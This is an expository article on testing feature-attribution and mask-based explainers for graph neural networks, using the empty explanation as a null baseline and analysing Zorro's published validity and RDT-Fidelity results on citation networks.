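# Empty explanations as a baseline for testing feature-attribution and mask-based explainers

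## How an explanation is made and scored

An empty explanation of a neural network's prediction selects no part of the input. It serves as a null baseline for comparing explainers, the methods that take a trained model and one input and return the parts of the input that the prediction rests on. Because an empty explanation uses no knowledge of why the model made its prediction, any serious explainer ought to beat it. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) included it in a comparison of explainers for graph data, where it matched two explainers that work from the model's gradients. The meaning of that tie depends on how explainers build their output and how that output is scored.

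### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network is a neural network for data whose items are linked. Cora, a standard test dataset, is a network whose nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and whose edges are the citations between them. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. The model's task is to sort each paper into one of seven subject classes, using the words in that paper and in nearby papers in the network.

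*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each layer of the network into three steps. First, the network computes a message for each pair of linked nodes from their current vectors. Second, it pools the messages from each node's neighbours into a single vector. Third, it combines that vector with the node's own and applies a non-linear function to get the node's new vector. Architectures differ mainly in the pooling. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each neighbour by how many links the two nodes have, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. After the last layer, a learned matrix turns each node's vector into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

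One layer mixes in a node's neighbours and a second mixes in their neighbours, so with L layers a prediction can depend only on nodes within L links of the node being explained. Funke and colleagues call this L-hop neighbourhood the node's computational graph. For the 300 Cora nodes they explained, using two-layer models, it had a median of 19 nodes and a maximum of 213. An explainer can select only from within this graph, which at the median size has a feature matrix X with 19 rows and 1,433 columns, or about 27,000 entries.

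### Masks

Funke and colleagues define an explanation S as a set of selected nodes V_s and a set of selected features F_s. These sets determine a mask M with the same shape as X. The entry for node i and feature j is 1 if the explanation selects both, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the nodes are papers and the features are words, selecting three papers and ten words sets thirty entries to 1, for the same ten words in each paper. If either set is empty, every entry of M is 0.

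A mask of this kind, with only zeros and ones, is a hard mask. A soft mask instead gives each element a weight, usually between 0 and 1, for how far it belongs to the explanation. An optimiser can adjust a soft mask in small steps, but soft masks have a known defect. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) discusses it as the "introduced evidence" problem. If the evaluator multiplies the input by a soft mask, a feature with the value 1 may become 0.37, and the new number may carry meaning or noise that the original input did not have.

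Turning a soft mask into a hard one requires a threshold, and there is no standard choice. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a threshold between 0 and 1. Funke and colleagues tried keeping the top half of the entries, keeping the top 30%, and rescaling the weights to the range 0 to 1 and keeping everything above 0.01. Some explainers score edges, so their edge weights also have to be converted to node weights. Funke and colleagues split each edge's weight equally between its two endpoints, so an edge with weight 0.5 contributes 0.25 to each node, whereas Longa and colleagues give each node the average weight of its edges.

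### How explainers produce their masks

**Grad** computes the derivative of the model's output with respect to the input features, using the same backpropagation that trains the network. A large derivative means a small change in that feature would move the output a lot. Funke and colleagues take node importance from the rows of the feature matrix X and feature importance from its columns. The method takes little compute, but Yuan and colleagues point out that sensitivity differs from importance, because the derivative is close to zero where the output has levelled off, even for an input that the prediction needs.

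**GradInput** multiplies each derivative by the input value, so an entry of zero always gets a score of zero. On word features, this restricts the explanation to words that occur. Raw scores from either gradient method can be negative or larger than 1, so they need rescaling to fit the usual range of a soft mask.

**GNNExplainer** learns a new mask for each prediction. Ying and colleagues aim to find the small subgraph that shares the most information with the model's prediction. Because there are exponentially many subgraphs, they give each edge a trainable weight, map it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, multiply the graph's connections by the result, and use gradient descent to raise the probability of the original class. A second mask covers the features. Penalty terms keep both masks small and push their values towards 0 or 1, and a threshold removes the weakest edges at the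 end.

**PGExplainer** trains one small network to score edges for all predictions. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), this network takes the model's internal vectors for an edge's two endpoints and for the node being explained, and returns a score ω for the edge. During training, the edge gets the weight σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/T), where σ is the sigmoid, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature. Lowering T pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. The small network learns to keep the model's prediction on the reweighted graph close to the original one. The top-ranked edges then form the explanation. PGExplainer has no feature mask, so in a comparison it is treated as selecting every feature.

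**PGM-Explainer** works without looking inside the model. It repeatedly perturbs the features of randomly chosen nodes and records which nodes it perturbed and the effect on the prediction. It uses these records to select the nodes the prediction depends on most, then fits a Bayesian network to them, which is a diagram of variables with conditional probabilities along its arrows. In *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) say its advantage over explainers that add up separate contributions is that it can show dependencies between nodes. For scoring, its output is a hard mask over nodes, again with no feature mask.

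**Zorro**, Funke and colleagues' method, searches for a hard mask over nodes and features by scoring candidates with RDT-Fidelity, one of the metrics below.

### Keeping the explanation and replacing the rest

The most direct test of an explanation is to feed the model only the input entries that the explanation selects. A model with 1,433 input columns still needs a number in every column, so a replacement value fills the unselected entries. Validity uses a fixed replacement value, usually zero and sometimes the feature's average. An explanation's validity is 1 if the model then predicts the same class as it did on the original input, and 0 otherwise. An explainer's validity is the share of its explanations with validity 1. Validity doesn't depend on the true label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction is valid if the model makes the same wrong prediction from it.

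Funke and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this test with a toy model of four nodes, which outputs class 1 whenever the four feature values add up to zero or more. Selecting nodes 1 and 3 as the explanation is valid when the other two are set to zero. But setting node 4 to −2, which is within the permitted range, makes the sum negative and changes the class, so the explanation's validity depends on the values given to the unselected nodes.

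RDT-Fidelity replaces the fixed value with random draws. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how short a message can be if the receiver is to reconstruct the signal within a tolerated error. Here the explanation is the message. The model receives

Y = X⊙M + Z⊙(1−M),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and Z is a matrix of random values. If a node has the features (1, 0, 1), the mask keeps only the first of them, and the draw is (0, 1, 0), then the model receives (1, 1, 0). RDT-Fidelity is the probability, over many such draws, that the predicted class stays the same. In other words, it is expected validity under random filling. Funke and colleagues estimate it from 100 draws, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 on the figure for a single node.

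They take each random value from the values that the same feature has elsewhere in the dataset, so each entry is plausible on its own. They argue that a feature is irrelevant when its value does not matter, which is different from the feature being absent. Zero may also have a meaning of its own in some datasets. Ying and colleagues had met a related problem when training feature masks. If masking sets features to zero, an important feature whose value is already near zero looks unimportant. They therefore trained with X = Z + (X_S − Z)⊙F, where X_S holds the true features, F is the feature mask and Z again comes from the data. Rearranged, this is the same mixture as the formula for Y.

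Finding the smallest explanation with high RDT-Fidelity is computationally intractable in general, so Zorro builds one greedily:

1. Score every node by the RDT-Fidelity of that node with all features selected, and every feature by the RDT-Fidelity of that feature with all nodes selected.
2. Put the single best element, node or feature, into the explanation.
3. Try adding each of the ten best-ranked remaining nodes, and separately each of the ten best-ranked remaining features. Keep the one addition that gives the highest RDT-Fidelity.
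4. Repeat step 3 until RDT-Fidelity passes a threshold τ, for which Funke and colleagues use 0.85 and 0.98.

The first step is indirect because a node by itself selects no entries, so all nodes would tie if the search scored them without features. The listing for a recursive variant mistakenly reverses the loop condition in step 4, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. Zorro uses RDT-Fidelity directly in its search, and its designers also use that metric to rank it against other explainers. The metric is therefore fair for comparing the other explainers with one another but poor for comparing any of them with Zorro.

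Funke and colleagues also define the stability of an explanation as 1/(1 + Var), where Var is the variance of its validity across the random fillings. Validity is always 0 or 1, so an explanation with RDT-Fidelity p has variance p(1 − p) and stability 1/(1 + p(1 − p)), which always lies between 0.8 and 1. An explanation that preserves the prediction in one draw out of ten (stability 0.92) therefore counts as more stable than one that preserves it half the time (0.80), and an explanation that never preserves it counts as perfectly stable. Funke and colleagues note this last case and report RDT-Fidelity instead of stability.

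### Size

The full input always reproduces the prediction, so every test of this kind must also measure the explanation's size. Funke and colleagues use the entropy of the mask. They divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get proportions p, then compute H = −Σ p log p. For a hard mask with k selected elements, this equals log k. With natural logarithms, selecting 10 of Cora's 1,433 features gives 2.30, and selecting all of them gives 7.27. They call the measure sparsity, although a lower number means a smaller explanation.

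Entropy handles soft and hard masks with one formula, but it depends only on the proportions between weights. A mask with the weight 0.01 on every feature therefore has the same entropy as a mask with the weight 1 on every feature, although multiplying the input by each mask would have very different effects. A mask that selects one element has entropy log 1 = 0. For an empty mask, the formula divides zero by zero, and Funke and colleagues assign it an entropy of 0 as well.

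Yuan and colleagues define sparsity and stability differently. Their sparsity is the fraction of the input that the explanation leaves out, so a higher value means a smaller explanation. Their stability measures whether the explanation stays similar after a small change to the input that does not change the prediction.

### Removing the explanation

Keeping the explanation and discarding the rest is half of a pair of tests. The other half discards the explanation and keeps the rest. Yuan and colleagues define four scores that cover both, and each compares the model's original output with its output on the altered input. Write y for the class that the model originally predicted. For a single case, before averaging, the scores are:

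- Fidelity+acc: 1 if the predicted class changes when the explanation is removed, otherwise 0.
- Fidelity+prob: the drop in the probability of y when the explanation is removed.
- Fidelity−acc: 1 if the predicted class changes when only the explanation is kept, otherwise 0.
- Fidelity−prob: the drop in the probability of y when only the explanation is kept.

The plus scores measure whether removing the explanation hurts the prediction, and high values are good. The minus scores measure whether the explanation alone is enough for the prediction, and low values are good. Longa and colleagues call these two ideas comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The probability versions detect drops in confidence too small to change the class. They can be negative, because a model may be more confident on the explanation than on the whole input.

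Fidelity−acc equals 1 minus validity, as Funke and colleagues observe, provided that both use the same replacement value and y is the model's own prediction. If y were the true label, the equality would fail on every node that the model gets wrong.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can legitimately disagree when the input contains redundant evidence. For example, a paper's subject may be evident from its own words and, independently, from the papers it cites. Either set would suffice for the prediction, so removing only one would leave the prediction unchanged, and each would score badly on Fidelity+. Yuan and colleagues also recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, because larger explanations tend to have an advantage.

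Two other kinds of test don't use this pair. The first uses synthetic graphs with a planted pattern, such as a five-node "house" that determines the labels, and compares the selected nodes with that pattern. Accuracy is the share of all nodes that the explanation correctly includes or leaves out, and precision is the share of selected nodes that belong to the pattern. The second, remove-and-retrain, deletes the features that an explainer ranks highest and trains a new model on the rest. Funke and colleagues reverse this test. They add up the feature masks over all training nodes, keep only the top-ranked features, and measure the accuracy of a model retrained on those features.

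### The empty and the full explanation

"Baseline" has two senses in this literature, and Funke and colleagues use both. Their "naive baseline" is the empty explanation, which has its own row in the results as a competing method, while their "baseline 0" is the number that fills unselected entries. The second sense is also common elsewhere. For example, Integrated Gradients, a refinement of Grad, adds up derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and Longa and colleagues call the neutral input the baseline. "Replacement value" is a safer term for the filler, because the empty explanation's score depends on which filler the evaluator picks.

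The empty explanation is the mask with a zero in every entry, so Y = Z and the model receives only filler features. The graph's edges stay in place because the mask acts only on the features. The full explanation has a one in every entry, so Y = X.

Several scores of the full and empty explanations follow from the definitions alone. The full explanation has validity 1, RDT-Fidelity 1 and both minus scores 0, but it also has the largest possible size. Removing the empty explanation leaves the input unchanged, so both of its plus scores are 0. Its validity has to be measured, because it depends on the model, the dataset and the replacement value. This measurement also determines the Fidelity+acc of the full explanation, which is 1 minus the validity of the empty one, because removing everything and keeping nothing produce the same input.

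A validity score therefore needs a reference point. Suppose an explainer has a validity of 0.40. If the empty explanation's score, the null score, is 0.05 on the same model and data, the explainer's selections preserve many predictions that filler alone would not. If the null score is also 0.40, the explainer's score is no evidence that its selections carried any information. Comparing raw validity across models cannot distinguish these cases either, because the null score varies from model to model. A selection can also score below the null score if it pushes the model towards a wrong class.

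## The case that a tie exposes weak explainers

Funke and colleagues measured the null score in twelve settings and compared six explainers with it. GradInput matched the empty explanation in almost every setting, and Grad did only slightly better. Funke and colleagues concluded that gradient methods explain graph models badly and that explainers built for graphs do better. Their evidence against the gradient methods is stronger than their evidence for the graph-specific ones, and some of their other experiments are hard to reconcile with either claim.

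### Twelve settings

The settings combine three citation networks with four two-layer models. Besides Cora, the networks are CiteSeer (3,327 papers, 3,703 features, six classes) and PubMed (19,717 papers, 500 features, three classes). The models are the GCN, the GAT, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and APPNP. GIN adds up neighbours' vectors, while APPNP predicts each node's class from its own features and then spreads these predictions along the edges. GIN is by far the weakest, with a test accuracy of 68% on Cora, 59% on PubMed and 48% on CiteSeer, while the other three score between 66% and 80%.

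In each setting, Funke and colleagues explained 300 randomly chosen nodes and ran the competing explainers with their defaults. The computational graphs are mostly small, with a median of 7 nodes on CiteSeer and 32 on PubMed. They left out SubgraphX, which searches for an important subgraph, from these twelve settings because it averaged 4,895 seconds per node on a small synthetic graph.

### The scores

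Each cell gives validity first and RDT-Fidelity second. The two Zorro columns differ in the threshold τ at which its search stops.

| Setting | Empty | GradInput | Grad | GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer | PGExplainer | Zorro, τ = 0.85 | Zorro, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
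| Cora, GAT | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Cora, GIN | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.96 |
| Cora, APPNP | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
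| CiteSeer, GAT | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| CiteSeer, GIN | 0.08 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.26 | 0.12 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| CiteSeer, APPNP | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
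| PubMed, GAT | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| PubMed, GIN | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.97 |
| PubMed, APPNP | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.96 |

GradInput scores the same as the empty explanation to two decimals in all twelve RDT-Fidelity cells and in eleven of the twelve validity cells. The exception is GIN on Cora, where GradInput scores 0.12 and the empty explanation scores 0.11. With 300 nodes, two validity scores that round to the same hundredth differ by at most two nodes.

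Grad does slightly better. Its validity exceeds the null score by 0 to 0.10, averaging about 0.04, and its RDT-Fidelity by at most 0.02. The largest validity gap, for the GCN on CiteSeer, is a net gain of about 30 nodes out of 300, too many to attribute to chance. On PubMed, Grad's validity matches the null score with three of the models and is 0.01 higher with the fourth.

The null scores also affect how to interpret the other columns. GNNExplainer has almost the same validity for GIN on CiteSeer (0.58) as for GCN on PubMed (0.60). But the empty explanation gets 0.36 on PubMed and only 0.08 on CiteSeer, so GNNExplainer improves on it by 0.24 on PubMed and 0.50 on CiteSeer.

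Funke and colleagues write that the empty explanation's validity ranges from 0.11 to 0.50, but the lowest value in their table is 0.08. The slip doesn't affect their argument. It remains in the peer-reviewed version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in 2023, where the validity and RDT-Fidelity figures are all unchanged.

### Why the tie looks damning

With every feature set to zero, the GCN on Cora still predicts its original class for 22% of the nodes. Restoring the entries that GradInput marks as important, each scaled by its weight in the mask, leaves the share at 22%. If an empty explanation does as well as GradInput's, then GradInput's selection has added no information, or at least none that the model could use. Funke and colleagues draw this conclusion for gradient methods in general.

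A tie with the empty explanation can't be justified as a reasonable trade of validity for size, because no explanation is shorter than the empty one. In the same setting, Grad's masks have an average entropy of 4.08 for features and 2.48 for nodes. Hard masks with those entropies would select about 59 features and 12 nodes. Grad's explanations are therefore considerably larger than the empty one, for a gain of 0.04 in validity.

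The choice of filler doesn't explain the tie either, because the tie appears both when the unselected entries are set to zero and when they are drawn at random from the data.

The test is also not too hard to pass. GNNExplainer's validity is at least 0.21 above the null score in every setting, and PGM-Explainer's is at least 0.12 above it. The strongest evidence comes from a side experiment in which Funke and colleagues ran Zorro on the same GCN with a low threshold, τ = 0.20. The explanations typically had one or two nodes and about two features (again converting from entropy), yet their validity was 0.73. Since a few well-chosen entries can rescue half of the nodes, an explainer that rescues none is probably weak.

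Gradient methods also plausibly fail here because a derivative describes the effect of a small change to the real input, with everything else left in place. Validity depends on what happens when nearly everything else is removed. Funke and colleagues point out that gradient methods do not optimise for validity, and GNNExplainer comes much closer because it trains its mask to preserve the model's prediction.

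All of this supports the fairly narrow claim that the gradient masks, as Funke and colleagues used them, did not help the model recover its predictions. They go further and write that the result "establishes the superiority of GNN-specific explanation methods", naming PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer.

### Are graph-specific explainers better?

The competitors return explanations of very different sizes. PGM-Explainer and PGExplainer have no feature mask, so they keep every word of each paper they select. GNNExplainer does have one, but on Cora its entropy is 7.27, the maximum for 1,433 features, so its weights are close to uniform. Funke and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. The gradient methods concentrate their weight on far fewer features, although Grad's node masks on the GCN are the same size as GNNExplainer's. Some of the graph-specific explainers' lead may therefore come from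 how much of the input they keep, and the table cannot separate this effect from the quality of their choices. Yuan and colleagues' advice to compare explainers only at equal sparsity applies here.

The lead also varies considerably between explainers. PGExplainer is as graph-specific as the others and keeps all the features of the nodes it selects, yet on PubMed its validity is only 0.07 to 0.15 above the null score.

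On a denser graph, the ranking partly reverses. Funke and colleagues ran the same explainers on Amazon Computers, a network of 13,752 products with edges between those that people often buy together. The median computational graph there has 708 nodes. With the GCN, Grad had a validity of 0.32 and GradInput 0.31, ahead of PGM-Explainer at 0.19 and PGExplainer at 0.16. GNNExplainer was well ahead of all four, at 0.77. These results omit the empty explanation, and with ten product classes it is hard to guess whether a validity of 0.16 or 0.32 beats selecting nothing.

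The same four researchers were more cautious a year later. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that tests nine explainers on the same four models. Six of the explainers use gradients or are closely related to methods that do, and none is the empty explanation. *BAGEL* keeps RDT-Fidelity as a metric, adds tests such as agreement with human rationales, and finds no clear winner.

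More recent theory suggests that the division between gradient methods and graph-specific methods is less sharp. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that GNNExplainer trains its edge mask by gradient descent. Let ω be the weight of an edge. If the derivative of the model's output with respect to ω is positive for every ω between 0 and 1, raising ω always favours the original class, so the best weight is 1. If the derivative is always negative, the best weight is 0. For a model with a single linear layer, GNNExplainer is therefore equivalent to computing the edge gradients and keeping the edges whose gradients are positive.

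The condition that the sign never changes is strong, but He and colleagues report that it holds surprisingly often in practice. They also describe gradient-based saliency maps as a consistently strong baseline in earlier comparisons, often ahead of more sophisticated explainers. Their analysis concerns gradients for edges, whereas Funke and colleagues took gradients for node features, so it doesn't invalidate any number in the table. But it does make the tie harder to blame on gradients themselves. GNNExplainer also uses gradients, and it beat the null score comfortably.

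### Zorro and its own metric

Zorro with τ = 0.98 scores highest or ties for highest on both metrics in every setting. Funke and colleagues report that, compared with the best competitor in each case, it raises RDT-Fidelity by 20% and validity by 11% on average, and shrinks the feature explanation by 94% and the node explanation by 72%.

The RDT-Fidelity part of this is close to automatic, since Zorro keeps adding elements until its estimate of RDT-Fidelity passes τ. With τ = 0.85 it scores between 0.86 and 0.88. With τ = 0.98 it scores 0.96 or 0.97, slightly under the target, probably because the search favours elements that happen to do well on its own random draws, while the final scoring uses fresh ones. Consistent with this, the explanations for the GCN on Cora reach only 0.88 when the search uses 10 draws instead of 100.

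Validity is a fairer test of Zorro, because its search never deliberately sets the unselected entries to zero. Zorro does very well on the citation networks, with a validity of 1.00 in eight of the twelve settings. On Amazon Computers, which method explains the model better depends on the metric. With the GAT, Zorro's explanations at τ = 0.98 have an RDT-Fidelity of 0.98 and a validity of 0.47, while GNNExplainer's have an RDT-Fidelity of 0.58 and a validity of 0.75. Zorro's designers chose RDT-Fidelity, which their method optimises.

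### The retraining result

Funke and colleagues ran their retraining test with the GCN on Cora. They kept the top 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 features from each explainer's summed masks and averaged the results over 20 retrainings. The model retrained on Zorro's top ten features reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for all 1,433 features. With Zorro's top 100, accuracy dropped by less than 0.01 from the full-feature result.

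Both gradient methods beat GNNExplainer on this test, with Grad slightly ahead of GradInput. Funke and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest that GNNExplainer does poorly because its feature masks are nearly uniform, and that gradient methods do well because they were developed for data without links and the test uses only features.

This is evidence against the idea that the gradient selections add nothing. If the weights in a gradient mask carried no information, their sum over the training nodes would rank the features more or less at random, and a random ranking would be unlikely to beat GNNExplainer's. On validity, however, GNNExplainer scores 0.89 in the same setting and GradInput scores 0.22.

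The two results can both be right. Retraining depends only on the order of the features, while validity also depends on the numbers that reach the model. Adding up many masks can also reveal a signal too faint to see in any single one. And retraining measures whether a feature helps with the task, not whether the original model relied on it for a particular paper. So the gradient methods may still fail to explain individual predictions, but the retraining result suggests that their masks contain something useful that the validity test missed.

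### Synthetic graphs

The synthetic test casts more doubt on the authors' interpretation. Funke and colleagues planted five-node houses in a random graph and trained a three-layer GCN to classify nodes by their role and community. Explainers with soft masks had to return their five top-ranked nodes, which gave them the advantage of knowing the right explanation size.

| Method | Precision | Accuracy | RDT-Fidelity |
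|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GradInput | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Grad | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| SubgraphX | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, both built for graphs, score below the empty explanation on accuracy. Most nodes lie outside the house motif, so an explanation that selects nothing already scores 0.84. Funke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in accuracy as a metric, not as evidence that GNNExplainer's selections are uninformative. The same caution seems reasonable when gradient methods score below the empty explanation on validity.

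On average, about four and a half of the five nodes GradInput picks belong to the house, yet its RDT-Fidelity is 0.56, almost the same as the null score of 0.55. Its node masks have an entropy of 1.61, which is log 5, so the node count and the fidelity score appear to come from the same five-node selections. An explainer can evidently tie with the empty explanation on RDT-Fidelity while selecting mostly the right nodes.

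The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model really uses the house, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Grad reaches a precision of 0.94 on a GCN with random weights, which has learned nothing about houses. The nodes of a house are close together in the graph, and derivatives probably tend to be largest for close neighbours, so a gradient method may find the house without explaining anything the model learned. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that the good performance of gradient methods here conflicts with their conclusion from the real data. They answer that some explainers do well in simple synthetic cases but fail to generalise, which is possible but would need separate evidence.

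It is also hard to explain such an exact tie by a weak explainer alone. A bad selection that reached the model at full strength should change its predictions, moving some nodes back to their original class and others away from it. The average might then be close to the null score, but it would be surprising for it to match to the hundredth repeatedly, as GradInput's score does in 23 of 24 cells. This pattern fits better with the model having received nearly the same input from GradInput as from the empty explanation. So does the result that gradient masks score far above the null score once they are converted to hard masks.

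## Why selecting nothing earns points

An explanation that selects nothing reaches a validity of 0.22 on Cora and 0.50 on PubMed. This happens because a classifier returns one of its classes for any input, even one made entirely of filler, and sometimes that class is the one it originally predicted.

### The default class

Suppose the evaluator sets every feature to zero, and suppose for now that the model then returns the same class d for every node. This is the default class. The empty explanation has validity 1 for each node that the model originally put in class d and validity 0 for every other node. If p_c is the share of explained nodes whose original prediction was class c, the average is

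null validity = p_d.

The null score is therefore a count of the model's predictions, and anyone can compute it without running an explainer. For the GCN on Cora, a null validity of 0.22 corresponds to about 66 of the 300 nodes. Funke and colleagues describe such high validity as an artefact of the trained model's parameters.

The formula also shows which nodes can separate an explainer from the empty explanation. On nodes already in the default class, the empty explanation has a perfect score, so an explainer can only match it or do worse. Any gain has to come from the other nodes. If an explainer's validity is v_d on the default-class nodes and v_o on the others, its margin over the null score is

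(1 − p_d)·v_o − p_d·(1 − v_d).

With p_d = 0.22, an explainer that rescues 10% of the other nodes but loses 35% of the default-class nodes has a margin of almost zero. A single tie can therefore result from gains and losses that cancel out, although this is unlikely to explain GradInput's long run of exact ties.

### Random filling

Under RDT-Fidelity's random filling, the model may return different classes on different draws. Let q_c be the probability that it returns class c when every entry is random. A node with the original prediction c then has a null RDT-Fidelity of q_c, and the average over all nodes is

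null RDT-Fidelity = Σ p_c·q_c.

This assumes that q_c is the same for every node. If it varies with a node's position in the graph, the evaluator has to average the values across nodes. Null validity is the special case in which the filler always leads to the default class, so q_d = 1.

A hypothetical model predicts three classes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If it predicts those classes on random input with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the null RDT-Fidelity is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.41. If it predicts the first class on the all-zero input, the null validity is 0.50. Reversing the three probabilities, so that the model mostly predicts the rarest class on random input, lowers the null RDT-Fidelity to 0.26.

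A natural first guess for either score is 1/K, where K is the number of classes. For RDT-Fidelity, this guess is exact if either the original predictions or the predictions on random input are spread evenly over the classes. The null score rises above 1/K only if the filler tends to produce predictions of classes that the model already predicts often. The published null scores across the four models on each dataset compare with 1/K as follows.

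| Dataset | Classes | 1/K | Null validity | Null RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.14 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.15–0.18 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.16–0.26 |
| PubMed | 3 | 0.33 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.36–0.42 |

The guess of 1/K is roughly right but not accurate enough to replace a measurement. On average, null validity differs from it by 0.06 and null RDT-Fidelity by 0.04. Some of this difference is sampling error, which is about 0.02 to 0.03 for 300 nodes. The rest comes from uneven class shares, which affect validity more because validity depends on the share of a single class.

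The default class also doesn't have to be a common one. Funke and colleagues trained the models on equal numbers of nodes from each class, so the biases are unlikely to reflect how common each class is in the whole dataset. This may be why null validity is sometimes above 1/K and sometimes below it.

The two fillers can even lead to very different classes. With GIN on CiteSeer, null validity is 0.08, half of 1/K, while null RDT-Fidelity is 0.26. Σ p_c·q_c is a weighted average of the class shares, so 0.26 suggests that random input often leads GIN to a class with at least 26% of its predictions. Zeros evidently lead it mostly to rarer classes.

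On Amazon Computers, PGExplainer's validity with the GCN is 0.16, which is above 1/K (0.10). But it beats selecting nothing only if the default class makes up less than 16% of the predictions.

### What a graph network computes from zeros

The assumption of a single default class holds for some architectures but not for others. A GCN layer first adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours, giving the vector from node j to node i the weight 1/√(d_i·d_j), where d is a node's number of links plus one. It then multiplies the sum by a learned weight matrix and, in common implementations, adds a learned bias vector. In a two-layer GCN with every feature set to zero, this happens:

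1. In the first layer, the sum of the neighbours' vectors is zero, and so is its product with the weight matrix. Only the bias b₁ remains. The usual non-linear function replaces negative values with zero, so every node gets the same hidden vector h = max(b₁, 0).
2. In the second layer, node i adds up copies of h. The result is s_i·h, where s_i is the sum of 1/√(d_i·d_j) over the node itself and its neighbours.
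3. The second weight matrix W₂ turns this into class scores s_i·u + b₂, where u = hW₂ and b₂ is the second bias.

The first-layer weights, which hold whatever the model learned about individual words, no longer affect the scores. The scores depend only on the biases, on W₂ applied to the first bias, and on s_i, a number computed from node degrees alone.

The highest-scoring class can change with s_i. If a hub has eight neighbours that have no other links, the hub has s = 1/9 + 8/√18 ≈ 2.00, and each neighbour has s = 1/2 + 1/√18 ≈ 0.74. If u = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the hub's class scores are 2.00 and 1, while each neighbour's are 0.74 and 1. The hub's default class is therefore the first and its neighbours' is the second, although all nine nodes have identical features. In such a model, null validity is the share of nodes whose original prediction matches their own default class.

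If b₁ has no positive entries, h is zero and every node gets the scores b₂, so all nodes share one default class. If the model has no biases, every class score is zero and the classes tie. The software then breaks the tie, usually by picking the first class in the list, so the null score depends on how the dataset numbers its classes.

The standard GAT and APPNP each have a single default class. A GAT's weights over a node and its neighbours add up to 1, and averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so every node gets the same scores. APPNP starts with identical class scores at every node, and spreading them along the edges multiplies them by a positive number, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The standard GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors without averaging and passes the sum through further non-linear steps, so its default class can depend on how many neighbours a node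 has. A null validity of 0.49 for the GAT on PubMed should therefore mean that one class makes up 49% of the explained predictions, while a similar figure for the GCN or GIN could combine several default classes.

Longa and colleagues found a related effect in models that sum node vectors. Fidelity was often relatively low for these models, even when the explanation exactly matched the planted structure, because summing fewer nodes gives a smaller overall vector.

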